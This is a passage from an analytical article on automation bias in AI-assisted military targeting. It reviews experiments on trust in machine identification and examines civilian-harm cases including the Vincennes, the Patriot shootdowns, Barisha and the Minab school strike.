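Brennan accepts that AI sped up the campaign but argues that analysts must still know when to question its recommendations. Their ability to do so depends partly on having enough time. An analyst who doubts one nomination in 50 needs to be able to stop for an hour without 40 others piling up.

Civilian harm is a poor measure of how forces used the time saved. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation of Maven's early use in Somalia, found no evidence that the system reduced civilian harm. But the number of strikes it assisted remains classified, and harm also depends on the rules of engagement and the pace of the war. Looser rules could have offset any benefit from giving reviewers more time to think.

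Records from the software would be more useful. A program that handles the whole file can log when a reviewer opened it, which items they looked at and when they decided. An investigator could compare how many minutes reviewers spent on source evidence before and after the new system arrived, on the same kind of target. If total review time fell, the force saved time on handling data if those minutes rose or held steady, but on judgment if reviewers stopped opening the source evidence.

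Logged time can overstate how long reviewers spend checking, because a file may stay open while the reviewer is away. The force would also need to know whether reviewers caught more mistakes. It could slip nominations it knows to be wrong into exercises and measure how many reviewers reject them when given 45 seconds, two minutes or ten minutes. The measured rates would replace the invented 20 and 80 per cent, and the test would take a few days of staff time.

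## What experiments show about trust in machine identification

Researchers have tested how often people accept a machine's planted errors, though in simpler tasks than targeting. Participants try to identify an aircraft or a target and see a machine's answer, which is sometimes wrong. In one study, people followed a wrong answer in fewer than one case in ten. In another, they gave up about half of their correct answers when a machine disagreed. Much of the gap comes from differences in the tasks and in what the researchers counted.

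### When it makes sense to follow the machine

A person who accepts a machine's wrong answer may be making a reasonable choice rather than showing automation bias. Suppose someone identifying aircraft as friendly or enemy is right 77 per cent of the time without help, and a program then gives the opposite answer. If the program is right 80 per cent of the time and the two make unrelated mistakes, the odds that the person is right are 0.77 × 0.20 to 0.23 × 0.80, or about 15 to 18, so the program's answer is slightly more likely to be correct. If the program is right only 60 per cent of the time, the odds are about 31 to 14 in the person's favour.

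In a simple choice like this, people do best to follow either their own judgment or the machine's, whichever is right more often. If that is the machine's, they will sometimes accept its mistakes. To show that they relied on it too much, an experimenter also has to know how accurate they were alone and what they could have known about the machine.

### Aircraft identification at West Point

Kahn and colleagues ran their experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. To match the cadets, they picked people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

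Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five clear images with no time limit and immediate feedback. Ten more rounds followed, with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features partly or fully hidden. In each round, participants gave an answer, usually received advice from a supposed team member, and could then keep or change their answer. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and their first answer stood.

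The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and whether it was right or wrong. They also told participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or that it was still being tested. They called these versions high and low confidence, but both described the adviser's history. Participants saw no numerical confidence score, which would describe one particular output.

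| Measure | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, as a share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of wrong-advice trials, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed their answer after any advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |

The three rows on AI advice cover only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. The adjusted row allows for differences in age, sex, practice score, AI background and trust in AI. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public. This is good evidence that the cadets gave way to wrong advice less often, and supports the view that trained people can work safely with such software.

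### What the percentages count

The cadets' rates of 3.9 and 8.3 per cent probably count the same mistakes against different numbers of trials. The lower rate is 20 mistakes in 516 trials. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier trials with advice. The total of 516 is so close to this that it must include trials where the AI was right, in which nobody could have followed wrong advice. About half the trials, or 258, would have had wrong advice, and 20 out of 258 is 7.8 per cent. The same calculation for the public gives 143 out of about 796, or 18 per cent. The rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public are therefore the better measures of how often a machine's mistake changes a person's mind.

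Even those figures understate how many mistakes would get past a reviewer, because they count only people who changed their answer and leave out those who had already made the same mistake as the machine. If cadets are wrong on their own 23 per cent of the time, as in practice, they would agree with about 23 of 100 wrong recommendations from the start and change their answer to match about eight more. Their review would stop about 69.

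The figure for rejected advice is harder to interpret because the researchers seem to have counted everyone who received correct advice and did not switch, including those who already agreed with it. The figure represents 229 trials, but only about 258 of the 516 trials can have included correct advice. If all 229 were real refusals, the cadets rejected correct advice 89 per cent of the time, although most of them would have reached the same answer alone.

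As a rough correction, if 77 per cent of first answers were right, about 199 of the cadets' 258 answers already matched the advice. About 30 of the remaining 59 ended in a refusal, which would mean that cadets who disagreed with correct advice refused it about half the time. But the same method implies that the public followed wrong advice more readily than correct advice (35 per cent against 20), which is hard to believe. Practice scores are probably a poor guide to the timed rounds, so the correction gives a better idea of the size of the problem than of the true rate.

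Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer, but they still conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. That conclusion is unreliable if the count includes people who agreed with the advice. A table of first answers, advice and final answers would show whether the conclusion holds.

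The paper has a smaller discrepancy in how often people changed their answers. Its discussion gives 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for the public, but its summary tables give 14 and 23 per cent. The paper does not explain the difference. The lower figures are about half the higher ones, which would happen if someone had counted each trial twice, once before the advice and once after. In both sets of figures, the public switched about 1.7 times as often as the cadets.

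### Why the cadets did better

The paper suggests that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful, but acknowledges that it cannot prove this. Skill at the task is at least as plausible an explanation, since the cadets more often had a correct answer of their own to defend. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50 per cent, so many had barely learned to tell the aircraft apart. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, and gains if the adviser is even slightly better than chance. Many of the public's 143 mistakes may therefore have been sensible decisions that turned out badly.

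The statistical adjustment includes practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. A person who gets 70 per cent right on average will score 40 per cent or less about one time in six. The adjusted figures therefore probably still reflect some of the difference in skill.

The cadets also knew more about AI, with an average knowledge score of 0.53 out of 1 against 0.27. Yet neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for each person's group. If knowledge of AI had protected the cadets, better-informed people within each group would probably have made fewer of these mistakes.

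Other differences could have mattered too. The course director emailed 529 cadets, and the 236 who volunteered earned a tiny bonus towards their grade. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the public sample. The public had answered three years earlier, before most people had seen a chatbot invent a reference. The researchers reply that recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. Their reply is good on identifying aircraft but weaker on people's willingness to take a machine's advice, which is what the experiment measured.

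Participants in the experiment read a one-line identification with a sentence about the adviser's testing, so the result can't show how cadets would respond to a fluent paragraph of reasons. Defense One (2026) describes the cadets as less likely to trust a mistaken chatbot, but nobody in the experiment talked to a chatbot.

The data on the public come from a larger survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little experience relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that beginners know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise a system's limits. On this account, the cadets did better because they had more experience of AI.

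The curve compares different people at one point in time, so it does not show that a course on AI would move anyone along it. People at the top of the scale were also less expert than their scores suggest. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly, so a high score mostly reflected familiarity with AI and experience such as programming or using everyday AI tools.

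The cadets' practice scores suggest that ordinary people differ at this task from those who would do it in a real operation. Horowitz and Kahn had defended their use of the public by arguing that there was no reason to expect such a difference. Experiments on the public may exaggerate how easily a machine would sway a trained observer, because the public are less sure of what they have seen.

### Simulated decisions to kill

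The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants played a drone operator, and the researchers reminded them that mistakes could mean the suffering and death of children. They saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

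In two experiments, a robot disagreed with participants' identifications at random, half the time, whether or not the participant was right. Participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of disagreements in a laboratory experiment with 135 people, and in 67.3 per cent in an online experiment with 423. When the robot agreed, they almost always kept their answer.

This cost them a great deal of accuracy. In the laboratory, participants got 72.1 per cent of their first answers right, but only 53.8 per cent of their final answers after the robot disagreed. Online, the figure fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Assuming that first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot disagreed, the laboratory figures imply that people gave up about 53 per cent of their correct answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. (The same sum for the online experiment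 conflicts with the paper's finding that people there held on to correct answers more often, so it is not worth using.)

Making the machine look human had little effect on how often people changed their answers. Online participants who saw a machine with no human features, which gave its opinions in a text box, reversed 65.1 per cent of their identifications when it disagreed. The figure was 67.9 per cent for a humanoid with gestures and facial expressions. This small difference makes the experiment more relevant to targeting software, which looks more like the text box.

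The participants may have been reasonable to follow the robot. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100, and the online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. Someone who expects to be right 55 per cent of the time, and thinks the robot is right 70 per cent of the time, should follow it. Their mistake was to rate the robot so highly when it had told them it was fallible and they had never seen its accuracy measured.

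Twelve rounds are too few to tell from a robot's frequent disagreement that it is faulty, though Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have noticed. A robot that was right 80 per cent of the time would disagree with a person who was right 72 per cent of the time in about 37 per cent of rounds, or four or five out of 12. The random robot disagreed in about six. An analyst in the first hour of a shift with new software would have the same difficulty judging the software.

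People mostly adopted the robot's answer when they were unsure of their own. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer had started with an average confidence of 66, and those who reversed it with 49. After reversing, their average confidence was 48, so they relied on the robot's answer to decide whether to fire while they were about as doubtful as before. A commander who sees only that the software and the analyst agree on a target would not know whether the analyst had such doubts.

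The stakes had some effect. Participants were less likely to reverse an identification when they had first seen civilians than when they had first seen enemies. This is reassuring, but accuracy still fell substantially.

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests with military personnel. Participants also could not check the answer once the symbol had gone, so they could only weigh a fading memory against the robot's answer. This is somewhat like approving a man's rating without access to the evidence behind it, but unlike reviewing a clear photograph of a tank.

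### Serving personnel and strike approval

By contrast, the largest experiment with military personnel found algorithm aversion. *Black Box Warfare*, by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, studied 2,015 Israeli personnel and appeared online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* on 2 July 2026. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system, according to the abstract that Schneier quotes, so participants saw something much closer to a working tool than a robot or a drawing of an aircraft.

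*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. More detailed information removed the difference. The study found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have repeated the fear of automatic deference to machines so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence, but he also stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

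The result seriously challenges the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. But comparing sources only shows which one officers trust more, and a test with known errors is needed to show whether they approve too many false targets. Suppose officers see the same 100 nominations and approve 60 when the source is an analyst and 50 when it is software. They trust the software less, but if only 40 of the targets are genuine, they are still approving too many from both sources. Preferring the human source is also reasonable if it is more reliable, and counts as algorithm aversion only if the software is at least as good.

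The two sets of evidence may also concern different judgments. Holbrook's participants mainly had to say what a symbol had been, while the Israeli participants had to decide whether to approve a strike, knowing the expected harm to civilians. People may accept a machine's identification of an object but still resist its recommendation about what to do.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers in military ethical decisions, found that participants often doubted the robot had any moral understanding, even when they agreed with its advice. One called it "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". None of those with a robot adviser described following it blindly. People do not always know why they chose as they did, so their written explanations are weaker evidence than their choices. Still, the distinction between intelligence and advice should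 worry anyone who counts on moral reluctance as a safeguard, because people who distrust a machine's moral advice may still accept its identifications without question.

Senior American officers' trust in AI is similarly conditional. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a described system at once to estimate how much each one affects people's answers. Officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was more precise, when people kept some control over it or when it was subject to international oversight. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission, and Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically.

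He studied officers' attitudes toward AI for strategic decisions in a crisis, but he thinks these attitudes probably carry over to battlefield uses. In *Trust but Verify*, a plainer account of his work published by the Modern War Institute, he warns that distrust also has drawbacks, such as slower approval of targets. The officers only described what they would trust, and nobody tested whether they would catch a wrong identification.

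People's stated attitudes to automation can be a poor guide to how they use it. In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002), Dzindolet and colleagues tested nearly 275 students in three experiments. The students favoured automated aids over human ones in questionnaires, but during the task they were more likely to neglect good advice from an automated aid than from a human. An officer who describes a cautious attitude to AI may likewise rely on it either more or less at a screen than that attitude suggests.

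### Telling people how reliable the machine is

Cadets at West Point changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, because testing is a better reason to believe an adviser than whether it is a machine.

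In this experiment, though, both kinds of adviser were right about half the time, so the description was unrelated to accuracy. One sentence about testing nearly doubled the adviser's influence, but the cadets were not distinguishing good advice from bad. Relying on such a sentence would serve them well only in a force whose claims about testing are honest and relevant to current conditions.

Telling users that a system has been extensively tested also does not tell them whether it is more accurate than they are, which is what they most need to know. A cadet who is right 77 per cent of the time should follow an adviser who is right 85 per cent of the time and ignore one who is right 65 per cent of the time, but either adviser could have been extensively tested.

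Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested a more specific disclosure, the reliability of the aid, in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009). The aid helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side by sending a signal to a target and waiting for a transponder to reply. If no reply comes, it shows "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. Twenty-four people did a simulated version of the task with aids of differing reliability, and half were told how reliable the aid was. That half adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately as the reliability changed. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson later built such information into the aid's display in *Beyond Identity* (2011).

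Explaining why an automated aid makes mistakes can lead people to rely on it too much. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might go wrong. The explanation made the students rely on the aid more, even when this was unwarranted. Knowing that shadows confuse a program may make its mistakes seem understandable, but people also need a measured error rate to know how common those mistakes are.

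Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, gave 18 people a simulated task of matching weapons to targets. The automation was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time, and it either organised the information or recommended a decision. When the more reliable version made a mistake, people's accuracy fell further if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information.

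The closest evidence on the effect of showing a score, such as 0.87, beside each nomination comes from a civilian task. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to predict whether a person's income was above a certain level. Showing the model's confidence in each case helped people decide when to trust it but did not by itself make the final decisions more accurate. A low score is a reason for people to rely on their own judgment, which helps only if they have information the model lacks. An analyst who receives a doubtful nomination and has only the blurred image the software used is in no better position to judge it.

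### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Task | Stakes | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | Friendly or enemy aircraft, with visible clues | None beyond a small course bonus for cadets | 8.3% of cadets' wrong-advice trials, 18.2% of the public's | 44.4% and 45.1% of trials, probably including people who already agreed |
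| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | The same | None | Most likely among people with a little AI experience | Slightly more likely among people with the least |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 people in a laboratory, 423 online | Recall whether an image showed enemies or civilians | Simulated killing, with a reminder about children | About 53% when the person had been right (laboratory) | About 28% when the person had been wrong (laboratory) |
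| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve or refuse a strike | Simulated strikes, some with high collateral damage | No evidence of automation bias | Less willing to approve when the source was software |
| Lushenko | Officers at two American war colleges | Judge described AI systems | Hypothetical crisis decisions | Not tested | Not tested |
| Rovira and colleagues | 18 people | Match weapons to targets | Simulated combat | More costly when the more reliable aid recommended a decision | Not the main question |

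The percentages for Kahn's cadets and Holbrook's participants are not directly comparable, because the 8.3 per cent includes trials in which a cadet had already made the same mistake as the machine and so could not switch to it. If we use the practice scores again to exclude those trials, cadets gave up a correct answer in roughly 10 per cent of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted them, still far below the 53 per cent for Holbrook's participants.

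Cadets may be more resistant, but the public in the same aircraft experiment also gave way less often than Holbrook's participants, at roughly 35 per cent on the same rough basis. The chance to check the answer probably explains a good part of the difference. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could see the wings and tail and compare them with a guide, whereas in the drone task the evidence had disappeared. If this explanation is right, an officer's resistance to a machine's mistake depends heavily on whether the officer can see the evidence, and results from aircraft photographs will overstate resistance to mistaken nominations based on phone records.

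In both experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, so they had a judgment to defend. In a targeting cell, analysts usually see the machine's nomination first. An analyst who has not already formed a view of the target cannot notice that the software contradicts it. The measured rates may therefore understate how often reviewers would accept a machine's mistake.

The advice was also wrong about half the time, far more often than any force would tolerate from real software, and the cadets typically finished the survey in 12 minutes. Reviewers would probably miss more of the errors if errors were rarer and shifts were longer.

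Neither experiment could measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because the software didn't mark it. Cadets who received no advice had no chance to change their answer, and Holbrook's robot commented on every image. To measure these errors, researchers would have to show people scenes in which the software had marked some objects and missed others, such as a launcher under a net or a minibus full of passengers beside it. They could then compare how often people found the missed objects in the same scenes with and without the marks.

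## What wartime errors show about reliance on machines

After a mistaken strike, investigators have to reconstruct what the machine showed, what was true and what the person using it decided, often from memory and incomplete files, whereas researchers running an experiment know all three. Officials and companies also have reasons to prefer one explanation over another. Public accounts tend to give a single cause, such as "human error" or "AI", when the deaths may have had several.

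| Cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Bad data | The file was wrong before the software or the staff used it |
| Wrong machine output | The software had correct data and still gave a wrong answer |
| Over-trust | Someone accepted a wrong output, or took the lack of a warning as reassurance, and could have found the error |
| Under-trust | Someone saw a correct output and rejected it |
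| Haste | Someone skipped a check that they would have made with more time |
| Policy choice | A commander or politician knowingly accepted the risk or removed the check |

A cause matters if removing it would probably have prevented the deaths, and an error can have more than one such cause. Some errors occur without advanced software. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), which draws on thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen, describes a "misassociation" in which a pilot linked information about a threat to the wrong location and attacked civilians and friendly forces there.

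### The airliner that the crew saw descending

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran used for both civil and military flights. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the aircraft.

The US Navy's inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's testimony with data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system. The data showed that the aircraft was climbing steadily, had reached about 12,000 feet when the ship fired, and was sending a transponder code of the kind airliners use. The crew had told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and had sent a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

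Fogarty's report suggests that the fighter code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport, because the operator who queried the transponder may have left his equipment set to the airport's range. If so, the code was genuine but belonged to another aircraft, and the error was a misassociation like the pilot's.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned them about F-14s at Bandar Abbas, and the airliner did not answer their radio warnings. It had also left 27 minutes late, so it did not match the timetable the crew had on board. But one officer called out that it might be a commercial flight. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning that the aircraft was a possible threat. The inquiry thought that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role.

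Aegis had the right altitude and the right code but never identified the aircraft as an airliner, so Kahn and colleagues oversimplify slightly when they describe the crew as rejecting a correct identification. The aircraft's label on the ship was "unknown, assumed enemy", the default for flights from Iran. The inquiry also does not describe anyone reading the rising altitude and refusing to believe it. The large screens in front of the captain did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to read a number from a smaller display, wait, and read it again.

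Haste and expectation, made worse by a poor display, therefore best explain the Vincennes error. It was a case of under-trust only in the loose sense that the ship had correct data but the decision did not follow it. Telling the captain to trust the machine more might not have helped, because his crew thought they were reporting what it showed.

### Two friendly aircraft that the Patriot system took for missiles

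On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading for the battery.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported several causes in 2004. The system's criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad and not specific to the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had probably failed, and the battery lacked some of the codes needed to query it. The battery also did not have its full communications equipment, so the crew had less information about wider air traffic.

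The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. The board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

This case comes closer to over-trust than most in the public record, because a machine gave a wrong output and people acted on it. But the crew had little means of checking the output, and waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. A 2005 report on the system by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, found that Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the war, at least eight of them successfully. A crew's trust in the system was therefore usually justified.

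The Defense Science Board also explained why a rare fault could cause deaths. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so friendly flights outnumbered enemy ballistic missiles by roughly 4,000 to one. If the system recognised ten real missiles and mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise four false alarms in 40,000 flights, so four of its 14 alarms would be for friendly aircraft. A crew member who knows only that the system is wrong once in 10,000 flights will badly underestimate the chance that a particular alarm is false.

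On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had again mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, describes an officer who gave the order to ready the launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so readying them was enough to make it fire. On this account, the people involved thought they could still decide whether to fire after the launchers were ready.

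The Army's choices contributed to both shootdowns. According to the Defense Science Board, the operating procedure was largely automatic and the Army trained operators to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more oversight of the system's main actions. The crews trusted the system too much partly because of their orders and training, much as the Israeli officers who accepted Lavender's ratings were partly following a procedure.

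### A correct detection at Barisha

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was focused on the compound. Project Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) retells this account from Manson's book on the project.

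A man named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he was in the vehicle with two friends on the way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, tore off his right arm and partly disabled his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is right, the software was still correct to detect a vehicle, but the judgment that the people inside were a threat was wrong. That judgment was about what the vehicle was doing there, which could not be determined by detecting its shape.

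Several explanations remain possible. The commander may have inferred too much from the detection because a machine had picked out the vehicle. The raid may have left no time to watch where the vehicle was going. Or the commander may have had other information that made the vehicle look hostile. To tell these apart, an investigator would need to know what the screen showed, what the commander heard about the occupants, and how long passed before the order.

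Barisha also shows how accurate software can contribute to a mistaken attack. Without the detection, the vehicle might have driven through the village unnoticed. Better detection gives a force more objects to decide about, and the force will get some of those decisions wrong even if every detection is accurate.

### An Iraqi strike with no record of the software

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, identified him.

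Later that month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for the strikes. The military was slower to acknowledge the civilian harm. A report in late 2024 found it "more likely than not" that the strike had killed two civilians, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, a repost of The Independent's article. In January 2025 the Pentagon wrote to al-Rawi's brother with condolences but did not explain how the strike had happened. A review released that summer admitted one civilian casualty.

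When the two outlets asked whether AI had caused the error, a CENTCOM spokesperson said a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson also said the command had no way of knowing whether this strike was among those Moore had described.

Both answers can be true if the investigators never looked for AI, but then the first one means little. Airwars, which has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm, says that they have not so far examined the technology used to choose targets. Investigators may confirm a civilian's death without checking which program, if any, had nominated the car.

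The cause of al-Rawi's death is therefore unknown, and it may have had nothing to do with recognition. If the car was the right target, the mistake was failing to see a man standing next to it or accepting the risk to anyone nearby. If the car was the wrong target, either an analyst or Maven could have misidentified it. Moore's statement makes it plausible that Maven helped select the car, but it does not establish that Maven misidentified it.

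Jessica Dorsey, one of the legal scholars who doubt the value of formal approval, told The Independent in *‘We want to use it for everything’* that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in any of its strikes. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has since created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. The notice should help analysts who read those products, but it will help a later investigator only if it stays with the target file through to the strike.

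### The school at Minab

The evidence about the school at Minab is much fuller, though the most important document is still secret. CENTCOM ordered a full investigation in March 2026. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg that the main investigation had been "all but complete" for months by September, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released it and said the incident remained under investigation.

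Sources disagree about how many people died. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran also put the total at more than 150, according to Hindustan Times. UN and Iranian officials whom Livingstone cited in March gave a toll of at least 168, including more than 100 children under 12. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, reports 168 civilians killed, while Lyngaas cites Iranian state media for a toll of at least 168 children. The last figure is probably the total for everyone, mislabeled as a total for children.

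The target database listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which it had once been. Livingstone reports that Amnesty International used satellite images to date the wall separating the school from the base to between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

In 2019, seven years before the strike, an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system not connected to the main target database. Staff looked at the building again in later years and still did not correct the database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. This is strong evidence of bad data. It also shows that the United States had the information it needed, but stored it where the people choosing targets would not see it.

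The site had the wrong label when it was entered into the Maven Smart System, which recommended it as a target for the first day. The recommendation was reasonable given that label, because the Guard's navy was high on CENTCOM's list. No published evidence shows that Maven misread an image or malfunctioned. However, OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026), an entry in an incident database, attributes more than 160 deaths in Iran to an "AI-enabled target recognition error". The entry is marked as AI-generated, and its claim goes well beyond what officials have described.

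The CENTCOM staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence made an error of omission, because they took the absence of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked the file. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its deficiencies. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says.

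The staff's expectation was mistaken but not absurd, since a program could evidently do some of what they had assumed. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said that the function had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for how many errors it misses or how many sound targets it flags.

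The administration wanted an overwhelming opening strike, and the first day's list had about a thousand targets. Maven cut work on target lists from the hours staff had needed in earlier conflicts to several minutes. Officials said the order left less time to finalise targets. But more time would have saved the school only if someone had used it to look at a recent image, a map or the 2019 note.

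Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut staff on the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. These teams map the civilian surroundings of a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Their review was not mandatory but had become routine, and nobody from the teams reviewed Minab. Officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the teams out of planning. At ten minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would have taken ten people about 17 hours each, or one person almost 17 ten-hour days.

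The Los Angeles Times says it is unclear whether such a review would have raised doubts about the school. The uncertainty is warranted because a reviewer who checked only the database would have seen the same wrong label, though one who mapped the civilian surroundings would have had a good chance of noticing a school with its own website.

Bad data is the best explanation, and the policy choices removed a check that might have caught the errors in the data. Over-trust probably contributed, but its effect is harder to establish. An investigator would have to find someone who would have examined the site but left it to Maven instead. The officials have not publicly identified such a person.

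The officials who spoke to Bloomberg were anonymous and may have had colleagues to protect. Their account also differs in emphasis from what officials told The New York Times in March. According to the Arms Control Association, those officials called the strike "human error in wartime" and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Both accounts could be accurate, because a person who wrongly expects software to check a file has made a human error.

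In *Rules of engagement*, a July review of Manson's book, Cullen (2026) suggested that the AI targeting at Minab might have worked as intended, with the United States accepting a high risk to civilians in order to hit an important target. The reported findings give this little support, because nobody could have weighed the risk to the pupils if the file listed the building as the Guard's. Cullen is more convincing when she argues that policy and technology can't be sharply separated, since people choose a system's settings and decide how to use it. At Minab, people also decided which databases Maven would use.

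The UN mission published its findings in September. It concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The White House replied that Iran was the only party to have committed war crimes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The mission's findings are not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require. But the mission did not need to settle Maven's role to reach them, which shows how the duty to verify can apply without a technical finding about the software. The school was visible in public sources, and the attacker had years to look.

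### Somalia before and after Maven

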